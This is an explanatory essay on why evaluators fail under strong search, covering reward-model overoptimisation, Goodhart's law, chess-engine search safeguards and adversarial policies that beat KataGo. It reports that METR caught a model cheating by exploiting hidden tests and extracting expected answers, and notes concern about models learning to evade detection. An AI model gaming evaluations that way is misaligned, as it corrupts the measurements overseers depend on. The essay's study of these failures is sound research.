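# Evaluating the reasoning behind an output to keep a metric reliable under strong search

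## Why do high scores become unreliable when search is strong?

An evaluation function, or evaluator, scores candidates so that people and programs can choose among them. A candidate may be a chess position, an exam answer, a piece of software or a plan. The score estimates the candidate's true value, meaning how good it really is, and any such estimate contains errors. These errors do little harm when the evaluator scores a handful of ordinary candidates, but a search that goes through thousands and keeps the highest scorer will also find candidates that the evaluator overrates. Researchers have therefore asked whether an evaluator is less likely to overrate a candidate when it also assesses the reasoning that led to it.

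A measurement from June 2026 suggests how much this can matter. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which expresses ability as a length of task. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the metric, leading models such as o3 had time horizons of around 110 minutes.

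METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had run in the same set-up. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. If METR counts cheating runs as failures, which is its standard rule, the model's estimated time horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If METR discards those runs, several informative long tasks have no data left, and the estimate rises to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours, far beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably. METR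 considers none of these estimates robust. All three come from the same runs, and they differ more than twentyfold because of how the cheating runs are counted.

### Selecting on a score

Search here means any procedure that produces many candidates and favours those that score high. A chess program using tree search plays out possible continuations several moves ahead, scores the final positions, and works back to the move that guarantees the best score however the opponent replies. Best-of-n sampling has a language model write n answers to the same question and keeps the one the evaluator scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the cycle repeats many times.

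In each of these forms of search, a candidate with a higher score is more likely to be selected, whether the score is high because the candidate is good or because the evaluator has made a mistake. Exploitation is the selection of candidates because the evaluator overrates them, and it doesn't require intent. A chess program does it when it pushes an unavoidable loss just past the depth of its search (the horizon effect), and a script that sorts 10,000 samples by score can do it too. Search is strong when it covers so many candidates, or is so well directed, that it finds the evaluator's rare errors.

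### Noise and rare errors

Suppose each candidate's true value V and the evaluator's error E are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the score is S = V + E. The variances add, so scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51, so the best score among 100 candidates averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5.

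How good is the winner really? Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. With both means at zero it reads

E[V | S = s] = s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)).

The variances are equal, so the fraction is one half and the winner's true value averages about 1.8. Someone who took its score at face value would expect 3.5. The search was still well worth running, because a random pick would have averaged 0 and even a perfect evaluator would have averaged only 2.5 from the same pool. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the situation to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item.

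In the next example, the noise is the same, but the evaluator also makes a rare error. One candidate in 1,000 has a true value of −5 but gets a score of 10. Ordinary candidates score well below 10, so an overrated candidate wins whenever the pool contains one. The chance that a pool of n candidates contains one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1% for n = 10, 63% for n = 1,000 and nearly 100% for n = 10,000.

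| Pool size n | Winner's score, noise only | Winner's true value, noise only | Chance of an overrated candidate in the pool | Winner's true value, noise and rare errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 63% | −2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | nearly 100% | −5.0 |

With normal noise alone, enlarging the pool always improves the winner's average true value, though more and more slowly. With rare errors as well, that average rises slowly until n is about 40 and then falls, and by n = 1,000 the search does much worse than a random pick. The results differ because, under normal noise alone, a higher score always indicates a better candidate on average. A candidate that scores 5 is on average better than one that scores 4, and the same is true at any height, so selecting for higher scores always helps. With rare errors, this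 remains true among ordinary scores but not among the highest ones, and a candidate that scores 10 is almost certainly bad.

Testing the evaluator on ordinary candidates would probably not reveal the difference. A random test set of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no overrated candidates. In that case, the evaluator would pass, and the test would show only some noise in its scores.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out in *Catastrophic Goodhart* what happens between these two cases, assuming that the error is independent of true value. The result depends on how often very large errors occur. If the error is light-tailed, which roughly means that large errors become rare as quickly as they do under a normal distribution, the average true value of the candidates above a threshold keeps growing as the threshold rises, provided that true value has no ceiling. If the error is heavy-tailed,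 and sufficiently more so than true value, the average eventually falls back to that of a random candidate, because a very high score is then more likely to come from a very large error than from high true value.

So independent errors can eliminate the whole gain from a search, but in the limit the winner is still as good as an average candidate. The winner can be worse than average only if the large errors occur on bad candidates, as in the example above, where I gave a score of 10 to a candidate with a true value of −5.

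Kwa and colleagues think that the errors of real evaluators probably depend on true value, which puts the reassuring half of their result in some doubt. To examine the tails, they scored 16,000 answers from the language model Llama 7B-chat with an evaluator called Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. A sample of that size gives little information about errors rarer than one in 16,000, so they also ran an optimiser to search for high-scoring strings, which found only small gains.

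### Goodhart's law

Economists and social scientists call these problems Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four effects.

The noise example is an instance of the regressional effect. They model the effect in the same way, with a metric equal to the goal plus normal noise, and regard it as unavoidable for any inexact metric. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) illustrates it with basketball, where taller people tend to be more skilled, but among the tallest people, the best few players are unlikely to be the very tallest.

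The overrated candidate with a score of 10 is an example of the extremal effect, in which selection reaches extreme cases where the usual relation between metric and goal no longer holds. This can happen because the evaluator learned a simplified relation from ordinary cases, or because the relation itself changes, as when wind exceeds an instrument's range and the readings come out too low.

A causal effect occurs when someone acts on the system in a way that breaks the link between the metric and the goal. Manheim notes that students who sit near the front tend to get better grades, but a teacher who moves the weakest students to the front should not expect their grades to improve. In an adversarial effect, another agent breaks the link while pursuing its own goals. The usual example is a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

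GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score by extracting the expected answer, which had no bearing on the ability METR wanted to measure. In this scheme, that is closest to the adversarial effect. The label presumes that the model has goals of its own, but the measurement is damaged equally whether or not it does.

### How far a language model's evaluator can take the strain

For language models, the evaluator is often an outcome reward model, which is trained to score finished answers. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured what happens as search against such a model gets stronger. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true value. This model labelled which answer in each pair was better, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. The searches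 then selected for high proxy scores. As the proxy reward climbed, the gold reward rose, levelled off and then fell.

The strength of the search needs a unit. Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far selection has moved the distribution of answers away from the model's original one. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms, which is about 6 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they fitted the gain in gold reward with two formulas:

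- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the entire gain is lost. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions at n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. Gao and colleagues explain the results with the same two effects as the examples above. Noise accounts for part of the gap between proxy and gold reward from the start, but normally distributed noise cannot make the curve fall, so they attribute the fall mainly to extremal errors.

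Those experiments used models of the GPT-3 generation. Khalaf and colleagues later constructed the extremal case deliberately, using 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They made the proxy match the true reward exactly, except among the top-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. As n grew, the true reward under best-of-n rose and then collapsed. When the mismatch was confined to the top 5%, a softer rule that picks at random but favors higher scores gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from roughly n = 50 onwards. Setting the right degree of softness requires a sample of true rewards, which proxies are used to avoid collecting.

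Khalaf and colleagues also offer a proof that, as n grows, the true reward either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once. They state this for any bounded true reward, which seems too broad. If true reward were high, then low, then high again in successively rarer bands of the top scores, it would reverse more than once as n grows. In the common case of a single bad region at the top, true reward still rises and then falls.

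The newest work asks how much search a given amount of training data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model answers as independent normal draws that the evaluator knows only through M comparisons between pairs. They prove that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further search cannot raise the ceiling. Since K is close to log n for best-of-n, the pool that is worth searching grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The returns to data are meagre too: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

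Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. For the smallest proxy, peak gold reward followed √(log M) with an R² of 0.992. Log M fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.990, and their tests could not distinguish the two. For the larger proxies, the tests favoured √(log M) when the labels were noise-free. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse. The result fills a gap left by Gao and colleagues, who in 2022 found no clean rule for the effect of data.

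All of these curves probably make real evaluators look more reliable than they are. A gold model is a stand-in for people, and people also make mistakes, for instance by preferring an answer that only appears to do what they asked. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up leaves out this second source of over-optimisation.

### Three things that "evaluating the reasoning" can mean

The reward models above use outcome evaluation, meaning that they score only the final output or result. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that this becomes dangerous once an agent is capable enough. They call an objective consequentialist if it depends only on the outcome, not on how it came about. They prove that, under certain conditions, maximising a fixed and imperfect objective of this kind tends to end in catastrophe, which they define as a result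 below a threshold no higher than what an agent ignorant of its environment could achieve. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives valuable results, much as stopping at the peak does in best-of-n.

The alternative is an objective that scores actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate what people do. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that this gives up much of the advantage of rewarding outcomes, which is that a designer can reward an outcome such as a cure for cancer without knowing how to reach it. Their theorem also does not establish that scores for actions are safe, since an evaluator of actions makes errors too, and a search can select for them.

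Process evaluation means scoring the steps that led to an output, or how that output was found. People use the phrase for three tasks, illustrated here by a student solving x² − 5x + 6 = 0.

One job of an evaluator is to estimate how promising a partial solution is, as chess evaluators do for unfinished games. A student who has written "(x − 2)(" is well on the way to a solution, so the evaluator should score that fragment high. This score is a forecast of the outcome, so a search that selects on it is again exposed to noise and rare errors, now at every step instead of once at the end.

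Whether a step is valid is a separate question from whether it is promising, meaning likely to lead to the correct answer. Doubling x² − 5x + 6 = 0 to get 2x² − 10x + 12 = 0 is valid but brings the solution no closer. Factoring the original equation as (x − 2)(x + 3) = 0 is invalid, but a student who notices the wrong sign can finish quickly. Process reward models, which score each step of a written solution, may track promise or validity depending on how their developers labelled the training data.

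The remaining job is to judge how the candidate was found. Suppose the student copies "x = 2 or x = 3" from the answer key and then writes out a flawless factorisation. Every line is valid and the answer is right, but the teacher still can't tell whether the student can solve quadratics. METR had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, and inspecting the final submissions more closely might not have solved it alone.

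Judging how a model reached a result requires a record of the process, such as a log of the model's actions or its reasoning trace, the steps a language model writes before its answer. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning traces. METR found the misbehaviour fairly overt and was somewhat reassured, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR added that it could be more worried by a future model with far fewer visible offences, because training might have taught that model to evade detection.

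## How do chess engines protect their evaluation functions from their own search?

Chess engines have combined strong search with imperfect evaluators since the 1950s, so their programmers ran into exploitation early. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) set out a design that engines still follow. A static evaluation scores a position without trying any further moves, and the tree search compares the scores of the positions it reaches.

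Shannon's sample evaluator counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, and subtracts the opponent's total. It takes off half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. A score of +1 means White is ahead by roughly a pawn. Shannon claimed only statistical validity for these rules and thought that any chess principle probably has counterexamples. Later evaluators added many more terms. Cafiero (2026), in *Chess*, reproduces part of the older hand-written evaluator of Stockfish, one of the strongest engines. That evaluator also scores threats, passed pawns and the squares on which pieces stand.

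Chess engines need search because nobody has an exact evaluator, which would let an engine try each legal move once and pick the best resulting position. Nobody can search every game to its end either. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves and that a full search from the opening would cover around 10¹²⁰ variations. An engine therefore has to stop searching at some point and rely on the static score. Looking three moves ahead for each side already produces about a billion positions to score, which is enough to find an evaluator's rare errors.

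### The score of a move is the score of a line

As Chess Programming Wiki's *Evaluation* explains, an engine scores a move by scoring the position that results from it, usually with a minimax search, which assumes that each player picks the best move available. In Shannon's worked example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, giving nine final positions. Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so White's three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, and White plays the first. The second move is worth −7 even if Black's other two replies to it would have been very good for White.

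The principal variation is the sequence of best moves for both sides, from the current position to the position whose static score the search returned. Engines usually display it next to the score, and it is the closest thing they have to a justification for a move. Black has a chance to refute White's play at every step of the line, and the search has already looked for such refutations. The only replies it skips are those that cannot change the result (alpha-beta pruning) and some that look unpromising.

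Minimax has a protection that best-of-n sampling lacks. Suppose the evaluator misjudges 1% of positions, independently of one another, and White is considering a bad move with three separate refutations. The move will look good only if the evaluator misjudges all three resulting positions, which happens one time in a million.

Black's half of the search also exploits errors. A good White move with 30 possible replies will look bad if the evaluator underrates even one of the 30 resulting positions for White. If each position has an independent 1% chance of being underrated, the chance of this happening is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. So minimax guards against some errors and magnifies others, and which effect dominates depends on the game.

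### Stopping in the middle of an exchange

Some of the evaluator's errors are systematic. Suppose material is level and White's queen can take a pawn that another pawn defends. A search that stops just after the capture returns +1. One ply (one player's move) later, Black takes the queen and the score is 1 − 9 = −8. The evaluator counted the pieces correctly both times, but the first count came just before the balance changed.

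Searching one ply deeper fixes this case but not the general problem. In Mediocre Chess' 2007 guide *Quiescent search and the horizon effect*, the engine author Jonatan Pettersson considers a pawn that two white rooks attack and two black rooks defend. Over the four possible captures, White's material balance goes +1, −4, +1, −4. An engine would therefore take the pawn if it searched one or three plies, but not if it searched two or four.

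A search for White's best line will tend to exploit the count by choosing lines that end with a capture by White, since the count overstates White's chances most in those positions.

A subtler error occurs when the engine delays a loss beyond its search depth. Hans Berliner named this the horizon effect in 1973. Suppose White is bound to lose a bishop within the search depth, so the line scores −3. If White first gives up a pawn with a threat that Black must answer, the bishop's capture falls beyond the search depth and the line scores −1. The engine gives up the pawn, then loses the bishop anyway, and ends at −4. Lecture notes from UC Irvine's *ICS 180, Winter 1999* (1999) describe a position in which a fixed-depth program can keep giving up pawns this way and probably lose the game.

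Shannon had already proposed the remedy, which is to apply the static evaluator only in quiet, or quiescent, positions. He suggested a crude test that flags a position as unstable if, for example, a less valuable piece attacks a more valuable one. The engine would follow each line for at least two moves, then continue until the position was stable by this test or the line reached about ten moves.

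Engines now do this with a second, narrower search, called quiescence search, which starts where the main search stops. In a simple version such as Pettersson's, it works as follows:

1. Compute the static score from the point of view of the player to move.
2. If that score is already so good that the opponent would have avoided this position earlier, stop.
3. Otherwise, keep it as a minimum, because the player doesn't have to capture anything.
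4. Try each capture, starting with cheap pieces taking valuable ones, and apply the same procedure to the position that follows.
5. Return the best score found, which may still be the static score from the first step.

In the queen example, Black is to move after the queen takes the pawn. Black's static score of −1 becomes the minimum. Black then tries the recapture, which raises the score to +8, and if White has nothing to take in return, the procedure stops. The main search receives −8 for White's capture and picks another move. The procedure always ends because every capture removes a piece and a full board has only 30 that can be taken.

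Without the minimum in the third step, a search restricted to captures would force a player to blunder if their only capture gave up a rook for a pawn. Programmers call keeping the static score "standing pat", and *Futility Pruning at Frontier Nodes* (Heinz, 1999) describes it as assuming that the player could pass. This assumption is usually safe, because a player with a free choice of moves can normally find one that does no harm. It fails in zugzwang, where every legal move makes things worse. University of Vermont's *The horizon problem* illustrates this with a 1971 game between Fischer and Taimanov, in which Black must either abandon a knight or let a pawn through.

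Quiescence search leaves the evaluator unchanged but keeps the engine from using it on unsuitable positions. *Quiescent Search* (2026) reproduces an engine's source code, which describes these as positions where "tactical moves may confuse the static eval". The boundary is only approximate, because a position with no captures can still contain a forced checkmate. Pettersson's version leaves those checkmates to the main search.

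Modern engines can still stop searching too early. In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) gave Stockfish 14 Plaskett's puzzle, a composed position that White wins through a long and surprising sequence. At a nominal depth of 30 plies, the engine scored its top choice for White at −2.84 and didn't list the winning move among its top five. At depth 39, after 18 minutes on a laptop processor, it scored the winning move at +3.99.

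Maharaj and colleagues trace the delay to Stockfish's time-saving rules, which make it search less deeply after moves that look unpromising. The solution depends on a sacrifice that leaves White further behind in material, so Stockfish had searched that line less deeply than its nominal depth suggested.

### When deeper search makes worse choices

Programmers long assumed that a deeper search gives better moves. Around 1980, Donald Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl studied games in which searching deeper gives worse moves, an effect called search pathology or lookahead pathology. A small model shows how this can happen.

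In this model, every position has two legal moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and it is lost otherwise. Neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and 38.2% of positions are lost for the player to move. This share is the same at every level of the tree because x = 0.382 solves x = (1 − x)². The evaluator misjudges 5% of positions at random.

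Now search one ply deep. A lost position is one where both moves hand the opponent a win, and misjudging either result makes it look won. The error rate for lost positions therefore rises to nearly 10%. A won position has just one winning move about 76% of the time, so a single misjudgement can often hide the win, and its error rate falls only from 5% to 3.7%. Over two plies the two effects multiply, and small error rates grow by a factor of about 2 × 0.76, or 1.5. Working through the exact figures gives these results:

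| Depth of search in plies | Positions misjudged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 6 | 15% |
| 8 | 20% |

Suppose instead that the two moves from a position always lead to positions with the same value. A won position then has two winning moves and looks lost only if the evaluator misjudges both resulting positions. With this change to the game's structure and an evaluator as noisy as before, two plies of search cut the error rate from 5% to below 1%.

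Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, found the effect in a game that Pearl had invented for another purpose. The players start with a board of random ones and zeros and take turns discarding half of it until one square is left, which decides the winner. The natural evaluator counts the remaining ones, and it becomes much more accurate towards the end of the game. Even so, deeper search tended to help only when seven or fewer moves were left. In longer games, it increasingly often lowered the chance of a correct choice, until the search came close enough to the end of the game to determine the correct choice. Nau later proved that evaluators with certain properties cause pathology in any game tree with enough moves per position.

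Deeper search works well in chess even though each position has around 30 moves. The best-supported explanation is that neighbouring chess positions resemble each other. A player who is a queen ahead usually stays ahead after any sensible move, so chess is closer to the second version of the model.

The number of possible scores also matters. *Pathology in heuristic search* (Luštrek, 2008) points out that each level of minimax removes high and low values from the tree, so an evaluator with few possible scores is soon left with only two. *Why Minimax Works* (Luštrek, Gams and Bratko, 2005) finds that minimax can succeed with continuous scores even when neighbouring positions are unrelated. In that paper, position values lie further apart deeper in the tree, so more positions are extreme and therefore easier to judge.

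In *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues later studied which combinations of factors matter most. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022), they found pathology to be worst where positions have many moves, neighbouring positions differ in value and the evaluator uses few distinct scores. They also found it in some parts of chess, although chess mostly avoids it. Quiescence search probably helps, since positions in the middle of an exchange have the neighbours that differ most in value.

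My model also treated the evaluator's errors as independent, which favors search in the second version. Real evaluators often misjudge similar positions in the same way. If both winning moves lead to positions with the same misleading feature, trying both adds no protection.

### Averaging instead of taking the extreme

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, replaced minimax with Monte Carlo tree search. It builds its tree one position at a time. On each pass, it follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches a leaf, a position not yet in the tree. A neural network gives the leaf a value v between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win), and gives each legal move there a prior, the probability that the move deserves attention. The program then updates the average value of every move along the path, so a move's score is the mean of all the leaf values beneath it.

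Which move should it follow at each step? Maharaj and colleagues give the rule, known as PUCT (polynomial upper confidence trees), which picks the move a in position s that maximises

Q(s, a) + C(s) × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

- Q(s, a) is the move's average leaf value so far, from the point of view of the player to move.
- P(s, a) is the network's prior for the move, so moves that look sensible to the network get more visits early on.
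- N(s) is the number of visits to all the moves from the position. It raises the bonus for moves that the search has neglected.
- N(s, a) is the number of visits to this move. As it grows, the bonus shrinks and the average value takes over.
- C(s) sets how much the search explores, and it increases slowly with the number of visits.

Suppose a position has had 100 visits and C is 1.5. Move A has a prior of 40%, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10. Its bonus is 1.5 × 0.4 × 10/81, or about 0.07, for a total of 0.17. Move B has a prior of 2%, one visit and an average value of 0.05. Its bonus is 1.5 × 0.02 × 10/2 = 0.15, for a total of 0.20, so B gets the next visit. If that visit also returns 0.05, B's total drops to about 0.15 and the search goes back to A.

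Once AlphaZero has used up its visits, it plays the move that received the most. This is a further safeguard, because a move with few visits won't be chosen just because one leaf had a very high value.

Averaging limits the damage from an isolated error. If the evaluator overrates one leaf by 1.6 on the scale from −1 to +1, and the move above it has 1,000 visits, that move's average rises by only 0.0016. The high value draws more visits to that region, but those visits reach new positions, and if the evaluator scores them correctly, the average comes back down. But if the evaluator has a blind spot and overrates the following positions too, the extra visits reinforce the error. Opponents have beaten strong Go programs by steering them into such positions.

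Averaging can also overrate a move that has a single refutation. Suppose Black has ten replies to a White move, nine of which lead to a White win (+1) and one to a White loss (−1). Minimax correctly scores the move −1, but after one visit to each reply, the average is +0.8. To correct this, the search must concentrate on the refutation. If the next 990 visits all go there, the average falls to −0.98, but if the search keeps spreading its visits evenly, the average stays at +0.8 however long it runs.

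Nguyen and Ramanujan built on this weakness to show that Monte Carlo tree search can be pathological too. They tested UCT, an older selection rule with an exploration bonus but no learned prior, on artificial games with only wins and losses. A setting called the critical rate controls how unforgiving the game is. At a critical rate of 1, whenever a player has a winning move, every other move loses. They generated 500 games for each combination of settings and ran the search with between 10 and 100,000 visits.

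At a critical rate of 1, more search eventually led to worse choices in every combination tested. At 0.9, this happened mainly in games with many moves per position and in searches with a strong exploration bonus. At 0.5, the problem almost disappeared. Minimax was also vulnerable in these games, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

They also proved that the effect can occur with a perfect evaluator. Far enough below any move, good or bad, the proportion of won positions approaches the same value. With two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, that value is two thirds on even levels of the tree and one third on odd levels. A search that spreads its visits evenly averages over these deep positions, so its scores for the good and bad moves converge even though it judges every leaf correctly. The proof needs a very large exploration constant, around 8,500 for a search of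 1,000 visits, but the experiments showed pathology at much lower settings.

Chess may resemble these games. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates for chess positions, using deep Stockfish searches in place of true values, and found rates above 0.9 in 40–50% of the positions. However, they didn't test whether pathology occurs in chess.

Playing strength suggests that search rarely exploits evaluation errors enough to matter in chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and its open-source successor, Leela Chess Zero, with and without search. AlphaZero's value network alone earned a rating of 1992, and a search of 400 visits raised it to 2470. The figures for Leela were 2418 and 2858, a gap at which the stronger player should score about 93%. These searches were short by engine standards,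 but over that range, search helped play far more than exploiting the networks' errors hurt it.

The prior has its own risks, because a search can correct the evaluator only in the positions it examines. Maharaj and colleagues also gave Leela a corrected version of Plaskett's puzzle, and after 60 million positions it hadn't found the forced win. The prior had misdirected the search, which spent 92.5% of its effort on a tempting capture with a prior of 15.8% and just 7.4% on the winning move, which had a prior of 7.4%. When they played the first move for it, the prior made Leela's search far more efficient, and it found the win after 5.5 million positions, whereas Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same point.

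### Teaching the evaluator what the search found

When a search returns a score that differs from the static score of the starting position, the difference is evidence about the evaluator's errors. Engines use this evidence both before and during the game.

Before the game, programmers can train the evaluator to predict search results. Stockfish 12 replaced its hand-written evaluator with a small neural network. Maharaj and colleagues report that the network learned to predict the score the old evaluator gave after a search of moderate depth. If a position scores +0.5 before a search and −0.3 after it, training moves the network's immediate score towards −0.3. The next search then starts from a score that already includes some of what the earlier search found. Maharaj and colleagues compare the result to a multiplier on search depth. The network was about half as fast as the old evaluator,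 but its better scores more than made up for the lost speed.

Ruoss and colleagues trained a network with 270 million parameters on 15 billion move scores from Stockfish 16. Without any search, the network reached a tournament rating of 2299, against 2711 for the version of Stockfish that supplied the scores. It had learned a great deal from Stockfish's search, but a wide gap remained. Training on search results is also limited because the network inherits any error that the search failed to correct.

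AlphaZero gets round part of that limit by learning from finished games. It plays against itself and adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term compares the network's value v with the game's final result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. The second pulls the priors p towards π, the share of visits that the search gave to each move. The last is a standard penalty on large parameters θ. The priors are therefore trained on the search's output, while the value is trained on results determined by the rules of chess. The value still reflects how positions turned out in the training games between two copies of AlphaZero, and may be inaccurate in positions that those copies rarely reached.

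During a game, Stockfish corrects its static scores with a table called correction history. After searching a position, the engine compares the search score with the static score and stores part of the difference under features such as the arrangement of the pawns. When it next evaluates a position with the same feature, it adds the stored correction.

Suppose the static score for a position is +0.5, the search returns +0.1, and the engine stores a quarter of the difference, −0.1. Another position with the same pawns and a static score of +0.5 is now scored +0.4. If later searches keep returning scores below the static ones, the correction grows. This works because a search visits many positions with the same pawn structure, and the static scores for those positions tend to be wrong in the same direction.

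Stockfish does not update the table when the player to move is in check or when the best move is a capture. In those positions, the difference mostly reflects an unfinished exchange, and storing it would distort the evaluation of unrelated positions. The table can correct a consistent bias only if the search has detected it.

### A judge that could reject moves before it could rank them

Nous, a chess engine from 2026, is a small experiment in what an imperfect evaluator is good for. The only account comes from its makers, in Pebblebed's *Introducing Nous*. Nous drafts a whole line of play with a diffusion model (a type of network more often used to generate images), then scores the line and revises it, without using a search tree. It plays at around 1600 on the chess site Lichess, a solid club level.

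Pebblebed trained a separate network, the judge, to score positions. Its scores correlated at about 0.86 with those of a strong engine, but Nous played worse when the judge was used to rank the candidate moves and pick the best. Nous played much better when the judge was used only to rule out obviously disastrous moves and Nous's own move probabilities determined the choice among the rest. After Pebblebed roughly halved the judge's error, ranking began to help too.

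The pattern makes sense if the errors are mostly noise. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of half a pawn and are independent between moves, it will almost always score a move that loses a rook below one that doesn't. Between two decent moves that differ by a tenth of a pawn, it will pick the better one only about 56% of the time, and the model's own preferences may easily be more accurate. Ranking also selects whichever move the judge overrates most, while a veto fails only when the judge overrates a disastrous move that the model already favoured. Pebblebed's result comes from one weak engine, so the exact thresholds may not apply to others.

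A conventional engine can wrongly predict which moves the players will choose, but it always calculates correctly what a move does to the board. Nous also lacks that guarantee. Pebblebed found that by five moves ahead, only about a quarter of an imagined line still matched how the game went. Asking Nous to calculate several moves deep gave worse results than playing its single best move.

### How far the comparison with chess goes

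The designer of a search over answers or plans can use the same remedies as chess engines: restrict the evaluator to cases it handles well, look for objections to each step, or use a slow, careful check to correct a fast one.

But these remedies are unusually easy to apply in chess. The rules define every legal reply to a move, so an engine can list the possible objections to that move and test them. Nobody can list every objection to an argument or a business plan, so a search for objections may miss the important one. The rules of chess also determine the result of every finished game, so AlphaZero could easily get millions of reliable training signals. For many questions people ask language models, nobody can supply such a result, or it arrives years later.

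Chess also separates the three tasks that people call "evaluating the reasoning". An engine's static evaluator estimates how promising a position is. The rules guarantee that each step of a line is valid, so no evaluator has to check that. The score doesn't depend on how the engine came to consider a move, and it doesn't need to, because an engine has no motives to judge. Two move orders that lead to the same position normally receive the same static score, and a winning move found through a bug in the search would score as highly as one found by design.

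## Can an opponent still exploit a learned evaluator that searches ahead?

The best Go programs search much as AlphaZero does and play far better than any human. But researchers have trained weak programs that beat them, so Go can be used to measure how well search protects a flawed evaluator.

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 × 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one.

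Most of the experiments use KataGo, a very strong open-source program that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaZero does. The number of visits per move measures how much it searches.

### Training a program to beat one opponent

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. In their method, victim-play, an adversary plays many games against a frozen copy of KataGo (the victim) and learns only from its own moves, so that it does not learn to imitate KataGo.

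The adversary also uses tree search. A normal Go program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, but the adversary uses KataGo's network to predict them. An attacker therefore must be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but doesn't need to read its parameters.

An adversary that starts with random parameters would lose every game to the full KataGo program. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained it against an early version of KataGo without search. As the adversary's win rate rose, they moved it to later versions and then gave KataGo more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

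The first adversary won through a quirk of the scoring rules. A game ends when both players pass, and KataGo without search would pass while it was behind under the rules used for computer Go. The adversary then passed too, and won 99.9% of its games this way. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and this adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. They then repeated the training against the repaired version.

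The second adversary found a weakness in KataGo's play. It won all 1,048 games against the repaired version without search. Against the original version with search, it won:

- 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move
- 82% of 50 games at 1 million visits
- 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits

Increasing KataGo's search about 2,400 times, from 4,096 visits per move to 10 million, prevented only around a quarter of its losses to the attack. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. At 10 million, a move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The attacker's win rate at 10 million visits comes from only 50 games, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%.

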